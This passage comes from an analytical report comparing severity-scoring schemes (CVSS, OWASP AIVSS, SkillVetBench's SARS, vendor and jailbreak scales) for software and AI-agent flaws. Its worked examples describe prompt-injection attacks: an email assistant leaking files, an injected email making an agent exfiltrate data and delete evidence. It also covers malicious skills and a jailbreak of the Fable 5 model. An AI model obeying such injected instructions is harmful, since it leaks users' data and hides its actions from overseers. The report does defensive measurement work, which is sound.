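Wunder and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi (2015), *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. Its 384 participants used CVSS version 2 to score three vulnerabilities given to everyone and seven drawn at random from the NVD. Their severity ratings differed from the NVD's in 38% of cases. The random selection makes this survey a better guide to ordinary flaws than the later one, although version 2 had different questions. Holm and Afridi treated the NVD's scores as correct, so participants who disagreed with a mistaken NVD score were counted as wrong.

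Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, compared 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students with it, and 19 security professionals. All three groups heard the same introduction to CVSS and then had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities. The researchers used the scores from the FIRST group that maintains CVSS as the correct answers. They left out Scope because even that group was still arguing about it.

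On some questions, 30% to 60% of answers were wrong, depending on the group, though usually by only one step. Security knowledge helped on most questions. Compared with the untrained students, for example, professionals had 61% lower odds of an error on confidentiality and 28% lower odds on privileges. The professionals had a median of six years in the field, but they did better than the trained students only on user interaction.

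Allodi and colleagues found some benefit from experience among the professionals. Each additional year of experience cut the odds of an error by about 14% on user interaction and 20% on privileges, and raters who knew more than the basics about attack techniques had less than half the odds of an error on attack vector and complexity. But only 13 professionals described their background. Wunder and colleagues found no such effect among 196 participants, and their result probably deserves more weight.

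None of these studies compares ratings with actual damage. NIST (2022) acknowledged that no ground truth for CVSS has been available, so expert opinion, which can be wrong, has to stand in for it. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026), two analysts scored CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in a program that runs software containers, after building a working attack that used it. They rated the privileges required as High, because the attacker needs full control inside the container. The NVD, Red Hat and Canonical had all chosen None, and SUSE had chosen Low. Holm and Afridi's method would have counted the analysts' rating as an error.

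| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 7.7 |

The sources agreed on the other six answers, and every score is High. Red Hat and the analysts both reach 7.7, but they differ on two answers whose effects on the score cancel out. Raters can therefore give the same score while disagreeing about how an attack works.

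### Same description, different score

Published records offer much larger samples than surveys. In *The Flaw Within* (2023), Zhang, Cai and colleagues searched 124,034 NVD entries for vulnerabilities with nearly the same description but different scores. They grouped the entries by the meaning of the description and the type of flaw, then required important details to match, such as whether the attacker needs an account. About a tenth of the entries (12,866) were in groups with differing scores. The raters disagreed most often about privileges.

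A group counted as inconsistent if its scores differed at all, as with 6.8 and 7.2. The grouping method was 79% accurate when the researchers checked it against entries they had sorted by hand. Grouping only entries with identical descriptions avoids these grouping errors, and 528 of those 2,234 groups, or nearly a quarter, had inconsistent scores.

When vulnerabilities with identical descriptions get different scores, that doesn't prove a rater made a mistake. The paper's main example is three vulnerabilities in HPE's Data Protector backup software, which have the same one-sentence description but scores of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. The researchers looked up the original reports and found three different flaws, all scored correctly. Someone had apparently copied the first description into the other two records. In another case, the raters do seem to be at fault. Two Cisco flaws have the same description,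 which mentions persuading a user to click on a link, but one record lists user interaction as Required and the other lists it as None.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang later repeated this kind of check but also required the weakness type and product to match. The number of inconsistent groups among Microsoft's own scores fell from 207 to 75, so most of the apparent inconsistency came from comparing different flaws. But those 75 were still nearly half of the 159 remaining groups, a high share for one company scoring its own products.

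In one analysis, CNAs and the NVD had both scored 43,997 vulnerabilities, and their scores differed for 26,931 (61%). This probably overstates the disagreement, because NVD analysts may not add a score when they accept the CNA's, and the sample excludes those cases. When Zhang, Massacci and Zhang counted a missing NVD score as agreement, 48% of CNAs typically differed from the NVD on at least one answer in records up to January 2025, but only 16% did in records from the following 14 months. Raters may have become more consistent, or the NVD may have added fewer scores, which would also reduce the measured disagreement.

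### Where the disagreements come from

A rater starts from a description, which may lack the facts needed to answer. In Wunder and colleagues' main survey, participants complained 67 times that they lacked context for the impact questions, against 9 times for Scope and 3 for User Interaction. According to NVD analysts whom Zhang, Massacci and Zhang interviewed, they may have to assume the worst case when important information is missing. A vendor who knows that the worst case can't occur will answer differently, and both will have followed the rules. (Vendors may also have motives for preferring a particular score.)

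Fuller descriptions could fix this, but clearer questions can't. CNAs have begun to write more, and the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4% after January 2025. In the comparison of CNAs with the NVD, though, each additional word reduced the odds of disagreement by only about 0.2%, so twenty more words would reduce them by about 4%. Whether a description specifies what access the attacker needs presumably matters more than its length.

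Some differences of this kind should remain. A Linux distributor may turn on a protection that the original developers leave off by default, which makes the same flaw harder to exploit in the distributor's version. More context can make the rater's task harder. In the experiment in *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics*, 29 students found it significantly harder to adjust scores for local security requirements on a network split into segments than on a flat one.

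Raters who have the facts can still read the question differently. The Chrome flaw and the Acrobat flaw both involve a victim opening a malicious PDF. FIRST officially scores Chrome as Network but Acrobat as Local, because the Acrobat flaw is in a program on the victim's machine that opens the file after something else has delivered it. FIRST's examples also recommend Network if the victim could load the file either over the network or from local media, so even a careful reader could be unsure about Acrobat. A similar problem arises when a vulnerability allows two attacks, one easy and one that depends on timing. One CNA scores the attack that does the most damage, while others may combine features of both.

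Better wording could probably reduce disagreement a good deal, and version 4.0 reworked the questions about scope, complexity and user interaction. But after its release, members of the FIRST group still spent several meetings clarifying user interaction, and revised the guidance. The stored scripting flaw resembles the leaking email assistant because in both cases the victim triggers the attacker's planted text or code by doing something ordinary. The 58–42 split over the scripting flaw suggests, though only by analogy, that version 3.1 raters would disagree about the assistant too.

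In its examples, FIRST already rates user interaction as Required for stored cross-site scripting, because the victim has to visit the affected page. Many raters don't know such rules. About 30% of Wunder and colleagues' participants had never read the documentation, and around half had last looked at it months or years earlier. When asked what the availability metric covers, 57% included access to data, although FIRST limits it to the operation of the service.

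The CVSS guidance is spread over three documents, but a typical assessment takes five minutes. Most participants used an online calculator that displays a short explanation of each question. Wunder and colleagues suspect that these explanations make people feel informed enough, though they didn't test this. Putting the rules for difficult cases into the calculator seems an obvious thing to try.

The evidence for training is weaker. FIRST's course had no measurable effect on performance, but only 11 of the 196 participants had taken the one for version 3.1, too few to show whether it helps. Allodi and colleagues gave everyone an introductory seminar and still saw many errors, so a short course is not enough to prevent them. Consulting the documents may also help less than it appears to, because people who look things up may be more careful anyway.

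Consistent scoring within one organisation seems possible. Cisco gave different answers in only 8 of 138 groups of identically described vulnerabilities, while the NVD did so in 61 of the same groups. Cisco knows its own products and perhaps has stable conventions for scoring them. Its scores are therefore predictable, but other raters may still disagree with them.

### Version 4.0, and experts without a rubric

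No published study appears to have measured how consistently raters answer the version 4.0 questions. The closest is *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight raters each assessed 15 threats from a sample of 25, answering the eleven base questions and ten more about AI agents. Pairs of raters agreed on the severity band 92% of the time.

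That result is encouraging, but it concerns AIVSS scores, which the researchers calculated by averaging the CVSS score with agent factors and multiplying by 0.97. A one-point disagreement in CVSS therefore changes the final score by less than half a point, and often leaves the severity band unchanged. The researchers didn't report agreement on the individual CVSS answers, so we can't tell from this result whether the new wording works better than the old.

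The evidence on version 3.1 shows that a fixed rubric does not guarantee agreement. None of these studies tested whether experts would agree more if they graded each case as a whole. Every group of raters used CVSS, and no comparison group graded the same flaws from Low to Critical by judgment alone.

A fair test would give raters using a rubric and unaided experts the same descriptions, compare their severity bands, and repeat the exercise some months later. Either group could turn out to be more consistent. Under a rubric, a small disagreement about one answer can move the score by almost two points, whereas an expert might sensibly ignore it. But experts may also weigh a leak of private data against a day's outage quite differently, since they would have no fixed weights to follow. It is a poor result for CVSS that 43% of ratings changed over nine months, but without the same figure for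 unaided experts, it doesn't support replacing the rubric with judgment.

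## Factor scores built for AI agents

CVSS has no metric for whether an AI agent acts without human approval, remembers past sessions or works with other agents. Two recent schemes score these traits directly. The better known is AIVSS, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

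### How AIVSS works

The rater first scores the flaw with CVSS version 4.0 (OWASP doesn't accept version 3.1 scores), then rates ten agent factors as 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful access, such as to cloud systems |
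| Language | Takes structured inputs only | Uses plain language for questions and retrieval | Plain-language prompts drive its plans and tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Decides from broad signals about its environment |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Leaves partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
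| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Switches in limited ways | Takes on new roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Takes part in complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code |

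The factor sum, F, therefore runs from 0 to 10. Two more answers complete the score. The threat multiplier, T, is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor, M, is 1.00 if defences are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if someone has validated them and they work consistently. Raters who don't know should use 0.97 and 1.00. With B as the CVSS score, the formula is:

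AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

The agent factors add part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10, and M then reduces the total. Because T reflects likelihood and M reflects local defences, the result falls between a measure of severity and a measure of risk.

Suppose a rater gives the leaking email assistant a CVSS score of 6.0. The assistant sends files without asking, follows plain-language instructions and behaves differently from run to run, so autonomy, language and non-determinism each get 1. Tools, context, opacity and persistence each get 0.5, and the rest get 0. F is therefore 5, and T is 0.97 because the attack has been demonstrated.

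- Gap: 10 − 6.0 = 4.0
- Uplift: 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94
- No mitigation: 7.94 × 1.00 = 7.9, High
- Partial mitigation: 7.94 × 0.83 = 6.6, Medium
- Strong mitigation: 7.94 × 0.67 = 5.3, Medium

Version 0.5 used a different formula, which averaged B and F before multiplying by T and M. With no mitigation, the same numbers would have given 5.3. Averaging could wrongly lower a Critical flaw in a simple agent to Medium. With B at 9.4 and F at 2, version 0.5 gives 5.5, while version 0.8 gives 9.5. Without mitigation, version 0.8's score can never be lower than the CVSS score.

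The change also makes grades from the two versions hard to compare. *Beyond the Mandate*, the study of Google's agent payments protocol, used version 0.5 to score an attack that reuses a customer's signed authorisation. The attack had a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4, which gave 6.3, or Medium. Under version 0.8, the same two numbers give 9.3, or Critical.

### What the formula forces

The sum in brackets can't exceed 10, so a flaw whose mitigation is marked as strong scores at most 6.7. It can't be rated High, even if attackers are using it to take over a hospital network. With partial mitigation the maximum is 8.3, which rules out Critical. OWASP set the lowest M at 0.67 because it thinks no defence fully removes the risk from an agent. This limits how far scores can fall, but a dangerous flaw can still drop two bands, from Critical to Medium.

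The agent also sets a minimum score. With F at 8, T at 0.97 and no mitigation, the formula reduces to 7.76 + 0.224 × B, so even a trivial flaw scores at least 7.8, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more is Critical. The table compares such an agent with a much simpler one, with T at 0.97 in every row.

| Factor sum | CVSS score | No mitigation | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
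| 2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

For the capable agent, the grade depends more on mitigation than on the flaw itself. Every flaw is rated High or Critical without mitigation and Medium with strong mitigation. With the same mitigation, a bug that briefly crashes a settings page would get nearly the same grade as one that exposes the company's files. When the factor sum is 7.5 or higher, any unmitigated flaw with a known exploit is rated at least High.

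The formula raises even a CVSS score of 0, which means no impact. This happens to help with a chatbot flaw that produces dangerous medical advice, which a strict CVSS rater can score at 0 and AIVSS would raise to 7.8 in an agent with F at 8. But AIVSS would raise the score of a harmless spelling mistake by the same amount.

OWASP tells teams to prioritise by AIVSS rank instead of CVSS rank because the agent factors can "significantly reshuffle" the order. They can do this when comparing flaws across agents. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 in a reporting tool with F at 1 gets an AIVSS score of 8.2, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 in an agent with F at 8 gets 8.7. This is the best argument for the scheme, because the same weakness can do more damage in an agent that can read a database and email the contents to a competitor.

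Within one agent, though, flaws keep their CVSS order if F, T and M are fixed. Each extra CVSS point adds the same amount to the final score, so the flaw with the higher CVSS score always ranks higher or ties after rounding. If F is 10 and T is 1, all the flaws tie. A team that looks after a single assistant would therefore answer ten more questions without changing the order of its list.

T could change that order, but its top two values are almost the same. If a working exploit is already known, evidence that attackers are using the flaw raises the score by at most 0.3 points. OWASP's reason is that exploits for agents are often plain text that anyone can reuse, and that AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into an attack. This is plausible, but a team with forty open reports would presumably still want to know which of those flaws attackers are using.

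### What the factors measure

OWASP's guidance is unclear about whether the rater should score the agent or the attack. The rubric describes the agent, including whether it has memory and what tools it can reach. But OWASP calls the uplift specific to each vulnerability, and its worked examples often score the attack. In one, a development flaw leaves an agent's logs incomplete. OWASP gives the language and context factors 0 because the logging failure is a code defect, although the agent may well take plain-language instructions. F is 6.5 and the score is 8.3 (High). A rater who scored the agent and gave both factors 1 would get 9.2 (Critical).

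Scoring the factors for each attack would solve one problem by letting them change how flaws within one agent are ranked, but it would also add ten judgments on which raters could disagree.

Some features and defences count more than once. OWASP tells raters to base the CVSS answers about subsequent systems on everything the agent can reach through its tools, and the tools factor then adds to the score again. If the email assistant starts asking for approval before it sends a file, the CVSS answer on user interaction changes from Passive to Active, autonomy may fall from 1 to 0, and a rater could also call the mitigation partial. The last two changes alone take the score from 7.9 to 6.3. The approval step may justify a lower score, but it probably shouldn't be counted three times.

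The non-determinism factor raises the score of an attack that works on 6 of 20 attempts, because that is evidence of variable behaviour, and lowers the score of one that works every time, because that suggests predictable behaviour. OWASP seems to think variable agents are harder to defend. That may be true, but most people would call the reliable attack worse. *Beyond the Mandate* narrowed the factor to attacks whose success depends partly on a language model's decision, which helps somewhat.

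All ten factors also have equal weight, so with B at 6.0 and T at 0.97, moving an agent from read-only tools to broad control of cloud systems adds 0.4 points, the same as replacing full logs with untraceable reasoning. AIVSS also does more of the arithmetic on ranked categories that critics of CVSS objected to.

OWASP partly concedes this by describing the scores as ordinal, meaning they give an order but not distances, and telling users not to average them. It tells teams to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because it crosses a band boundary. It is hard to see why a gap of 0.4 should matter near 7.0 if a gap of 0.3 doesn't matter near 9.5. The bands come from CVSS, although OWASP warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS scores.

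The lowest M, 0.67, is also provisional. OWASP says it will adjust the value, which the designers chose by consensus, as organisations report how well their defences work.

### The formula against its own contributors

OWASP's document gives both formula scores and an expert ranking for the same ten risks, so readers can compare the rubric with expert judgment directly. Each formula score comes from one example scenario, with T at 0.97 and no mitigation. The ranking comes from a December 2025 survey of contributors. OWASP describes the survey results in groups, and the last column uses the same groups.

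| Risk | CVSS | AIVSS | Place in contributors' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 9.7 | Highest |
| Supply chain and dependencies | 9.3 | 9.7 | Middle |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | Low |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 9.2 | Near the top |
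| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 8.3 | Low |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 | Near the top |

The two orders are almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.03 if risks in the same group count as tied. They differ most on goal and instruction manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection. It is last under the formula but just behind access control in the contributors' order.

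The agent factors contributed little to this because they hardly changed the CVSS order. The correlation between the CVSS and AIVSS columns is 0.98, and the same four risks are at the bottom of both, in the same order. The factors raised all the scores, which increased the number of cases rated Critical from three of ten under CVSS to seven under AIVSS. A team that followed OWASP's advice to ignore differences within a band would have to treat those seven as equally urgent.

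Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of scenarios. For goal manipulation, OWASP scored a scenario in which an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, with no tools involved. The document also includes in this category an email that makes an agent find sensitive information, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence, which would score far higher. Contributors ranked whole categories, and they may have had the email in mind.

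Some of OWASP's CVSS answers are also doubtful. In the goal manipulation case, OWASP rates user interaction as Active because the attacker must converse with the assistant, but CVSS counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. Answering None would raise the base score. In the critical systems case, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply. OWASP records no effect on any subsequent system, but a rater who counted the city as a subsequent system would disagree. An ordinary security team will have trouble with these questions if the people who wrote the scheme do.

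The contributors could still be wrong. They helped write the framework, so OWASP is generous in calling their survey an external validation signal. OWASP also doesn't say how many replied. The average scores for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the available range, which OWASP takes as a sign that the risks are closely connected. It could also mean that contributors disagreed and their differences averaged out.

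The document opens with a third ranking, which orders the risks by what OWASP calls expert-assessed severity. Goal manipulation is tenth in this ranking and cascading failures are third, whereas the survey puts cascading failures near the bottom. So two sets of expert judgments in the same publication also conflict, though OWASP doesn't explain how it arrived at the opening ranking.

OWASP recommends that a committee use AIVSS scores together with qualitative judgment to classify each system before release. It is also working on a version of the SSVC decision tree for AI agents.

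### SkillVetBench: an agent score beside CVSS

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, took a different approach and kept the agent score separate from CVSS. They grade skills, which are add-ons that anyone can publish to give an agent new abilities. A skill consists largely of plain-language instructions, so a malicious one may contain no suspicious code. Their Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) rates five dimensions from 0 to 3:

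- Instruction fidelity risk (IFR): how easily outside text can redirect the skill
- Data gravity (DG): how sensitive the data is
- Action irreversibility (AI): whether anyone can undo what the skill does
- Blast radius (BR): whether harm stays with one user or spreads to a team, a platform or other organisations
- Chain amplification (CA): how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others

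SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7

The division puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10, with the same bands as CVSS. These questions relate more directly to harm than those of AIVSS, which mostly concern the type of agent. Irreversibility and blast radius cover things that CVSS barely records. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a design choice. They gave data and irreversibility less weight because these overlap with the CVSS impact questions.

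In their example, a skill searches a user's mailbox and deletes messages on request. The ratings, in the order above, are 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, which give a score of 19.5 ÷ 2.7 = 7.2, or High. They rate the blast radius 1 because the harm is limited to the user's own mailbox, but their rubric assigns 0 to harm to a single user and 1 to harm to a team. Correcting this small slip lowers the score to 6.5, or Medium.

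Hossain and colleagues report the average dimension scores and average CVSS 4.0 score for each type of problem found in 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills. Applying their formula to the dimension averages gives the SARS column below.

| Main problem | SARS | CVSS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Command injection | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Privilege abuse | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
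| Prompt injection | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Unsafe file operations | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Data exposure | 5.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Supply chain | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| No issue | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The scores differ most for data exposure and supply chain problems, which CVSS rates well inside Low and SARS rates Medium. Prompt injection and unsafe file operations also move from Low under CVSS to Medium under SARS. Hossain and colleagues argue that the danger in data exposure and supply chain skills comes from instructions or from components the skill loads later, and that CVSS can't model either.

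However, the two scores rank the categories almost identically. The only change is that data exposure moves above supply chain, by 0.02 points before rounding. SARS mainly adds two to three points to every malicious category. Instruction fidelity and chain amplification account for most of that increase, since both average around 2 in every malicious category and together contribute about three points. They help separate malicious skills from harmless ones but do little to rank malicious skills by severity.

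The low CVSS score for data exposure is also suspicious. CVSS covers confidentiality, and a serious leak over a network, with no login or user action needed, would normally be rated High. An average of 1.8 suggests that the rater, a language model, often recorded little or no leak. The same model also answered the SARS questions and decided whether each skill was malicious. So the gap may partly reflect how the model filled in the CVSS vector, and the agreement between high SARS scores and malicious verdicts isn't independent evidence for either.

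On the project's public leaderboard, CVSS rated 164 of 1,299 evaluations High or Critical, while SARS rated only 48 that severely. Hossain and colleagues explain that a high SARS rating requires several dimensions to be high together, whereas serious damage through code is enough for a high CVSS rating. The common complaint that CVSS understates the danger of agents therefore doesn't hold for every kind of skill.

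The case for keeping the CVSS and SARS scores separate is persuasive. A skill with a low CVSS score and a high SARS score needs different treatment from one with the reverse, and a single number would hide this. AIVSS combines its components into one number, so a reader who sees only 7.9 can't tell a serious flaw in a simple tool from a minor flaw in a powerful agent. OWASP makes recording the components optional, but it should arguably be compulsory, as it is for the CVSS vector.

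### What anyone has tested

No published study appears to have tested whether AIVSS or SARS predicts which flaws attackers will use or how much damage follows. SkillVetBench comes closest. Its judge correctly labelled all 78 malicious skills and all 22 harmless ones, which shows that it could detect malicious skills in a small sample, but not that it could grade their severity.

The SARS scores also depend heavily on which model does the rating. Across four models rating the labelled skills, the share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%, and the average SARS score from 1.7 to 5.6. All four are open models from 2023 or 2024, so current models may agree more closely. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several judges, but they don't report how consistently human raters apply the five dimensions.

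The only study of agreement on AIVSS scores is the eight-rater exercise in *Beyond the Mandate*. Pairs of raters agreed 92% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the band from the researchers' original scoring. Two measures that correct for chance differed, with Gwet's AC2 at 0.98 and Krippendorff's alpha at 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98). Both give partial credit for near misses, but AC2 is less affected when most cases fall in the same band. Alpha suggests that agreement is good, but with only 25 threats the estimate is very uncertain.

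Unlike an ordinary team, the raters practised on two examples first and had extra rules from the researchers about when non-determinism and self-modification apply. The exercise also used version 0.5. Version 0.8 might produce even higher agreement on bands, but that wouldn't necessarily mean better scoring. If every unmitigated flaw in a capable agent is High or Critical, raters have only two bands left to disagree about.

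The researchers fixed T and M for everyone, so no rater had to judge how strong the defences were. In version 0.8, M can affect the score more than any one of the ten factors. Moving a factor from 0 to 1 adds at most one point, while moving from no mitigation to strong mitigation can subtract 3.3, so anyone who wants a lower grade has an obvious incentive to overstate the defences.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on how consistently people would judge the strength of a defence. Two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, for a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.73. They mostly disagreed about controls that were documented but left no separate evidence to inspect, such as vulnerability scanning that nobody had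 made a required step. AIVSS raters face the same difficulty when they choose M by deciding whether a defence is partial or strong. Two assessors are too few to generalise from, and the scale was different, but a one-level disagreement about M would be enough to change a score from 9.0 to 7.5.

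## Expert judgment without a formula

An expert who grades a case as a whole makes one choice instead of the 23 that AIVSS requires. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this kind of judgment the clinical method. It relies on "informal contemplation" and sometimes on discussion with others, as in a case conference.

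### From report to label

In the case of the leaking email assistant, an expert would probably start by reading the report and rerunning the attack, partly to check the figure of 6 successes in 20. The expert would then ask questions that the report may not answer, such as which files the assistant can open and how many customers have connected a file store. Next, the expert would compare the leak with similar cases. Perhaps the team graded a calendar bug High last spring, and this leak seems worse because files hold more information than appointments do. A colleague from the product team may object that the attack works only if the user asks for a summary. They then agree on a label and may write down a sentence or two of reasons.

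The comparison with past cases matters because a word like High means little without examples. Two companies with different past cases can each grade consistently and still disagree. New kinds of attack have few past cases to compare with, and companies keep many of those private. Anthropic's disclosure programme for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is one exception. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers in the programme may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company.

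### How much of this vendors have written down

Microsoft labels flaws Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. According to definitions reproduced by the security company Tripwire, a Critical flaw lets an attacker run code without any action by the user, or during unavoidable everyday use such as opening an email. An Important flaw could compromise user data, among other things. On a plain reading of these definitions, a data leak is Important no matter how easy the attack is.

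For AI systems Microsoft has a separate table. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) had earlier written guidance on triaging machine-learning flaws, as a supplement to Microsoft's ordinary criteria. In the current table, Microsoft lists ten types of flaw with 24 possible outcomes, and for most types a single further question decides the grade:

- **Prompt injection** that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important if it needs some, such as a click.
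- **Poisoning** a model during training is Critical if the model's output reaches or affects other users, and Low if it affects only the attacker.
- **Extracting information** through a model gets a grade that depends on how confidential the information is, using the data classes from Microsoft's severity table for online services.

An expert using the table has fairly little to decide. For the email assistant, the main open question is whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. Under Microsoft's general definition, opening an email is unavoidable everyday use, so by analogy the leak is probably Critical. A grader who gives more weight to the phrase "one or more clicks" could rate it Important.

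Fixed rubrics leave some decisions to judgment. Microsoft gives no rule for how much ease of exploitation counts, and it uses its discretion for flaws that fit none of the ten types. It separately assesses attacks that only influence a model's output, treating them as content issues. The medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice might well be assessed this way. Intigriti, a bug bounty company, argues that CVSS suits many AI security findings but that AI safety findings need grading specific to each customer.

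Anthropic's published scheme for jailbreaks followed a dispute about how serious one of them was. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could reproduce the same results, and it regarded the case as borderline and close to routine defensive work. The officials and Anthropic had no shared scale that would have shown where their judgments of the technique differed.

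Anthropic then published a draft scale for such cases, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four things and add them up:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
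- how easily an attacker could find the technique

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, grading stops and the level is 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same output today would get a 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A grade on this scale therefore needs a date. The grade also depends on how easily attackers could find the technique, which brings in some likelihood and makes it closer to a measure of risk than of severity.

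An expert may raise the resulting level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output may be dangerous enough on its own, there may be no fix in the near term, or the jailbreak may be much worse in combination with other open findings. Other companies also let grades or payments move upward. In its Windows guidance, Microsoft gives a flaw the rating of a worse class if it can reach that class by combining with behaviour the designers intended. SecurityWeek reports that Google's bounty panel pays the highest amount allowed by either its abuse table or its security table.

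A rule like this makes it harder to argue for a lower grade. But experts make mistakes in both directions, so blocking only the ones that lower grades will raise the average.

Resilient Cyber's main criticism of the Anthropic scale is that it leaves out where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak might matter little in a customer service chatbot but a great deal in an agent that can change production systems. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. This sounds close to Anthropic's draft.

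OpenAI's safety bounty programme leaves more to staff judgment. Two teams triage reports, passing them to each other as needed, and may consider flaws outside the listed categories case by case (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that the company pays up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues but sets the amounts at its own discretion.

The one firm number in the rules is a 50% minimum success rate for prompt injections that hijack an agent. The email attack, which worked in 6 of 20 attempts, wouldn't qualify. A threshold is also less exact than it looks when researchers make only a few attempts. An attack that truly works half the time would fall below 50% in about 41% of 20-attempt tests.

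Google bases the size of a reward mostly on the type of attack and the importance of the product. It pays up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data in flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 in others, according to SecurityWeek. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define abuse risks as features that can cause unexpected damage when misused. For these risks, a panel starts from a table of impact and probability but makes the final decision itself.

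### Microsoft's labels beside its scores

Microsoft publishes both a severity label and a CVSS score for many of its flaws, so the two methods can be compared on the same cases. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787*, which reproduces the details of an information leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat, lists the label as Critical but the score as 7.5, which is High on the CVSS scale. For another Copilot leak, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* lists a Critical label and a score of 9.3, which is also Critical on the CVSS scale.

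The two vectors differ only on scope and integrity. Microsoft rated scope Unchanged and integrity None for the Business Chat leak, and Changed and Low for the second leak. Microsoft and NIST disagreed on the same two questions about EchoLeak, which has the same Microsoft vector as the second leak. The two Copilot flaws may really differ in these respects, or Microsoft's staff may have read the questions differently on two occasions. Either way, both leaks got the same label, since the AI table doesn't cover scope or integrity.

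The mismatch also comes from the rules themselves. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that only leaks data, without altering anything or stopping the service, can score at most 7.5 with scope Unchanged and 8.6 with scope Changed, so it can never be Critical. Microsoft's AI table rates such a leak Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data by prompt injection without any user interaction. For these flaws, Microsoft's label and the CVSS band will always disagree, even if everyone answers every question correctly.

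Two Copilot flaws are too few to show how often this happens in AI products. Tripwire compared labels and version 3.1 scores for 5,926 vulnerabilities across Microsoft products from 2017 to 2024. The last column below shows the share of flaws with each label that were exploited.

| Microsoft's label | Flaws | Mean score | Median score | Exploited | Share exploited |
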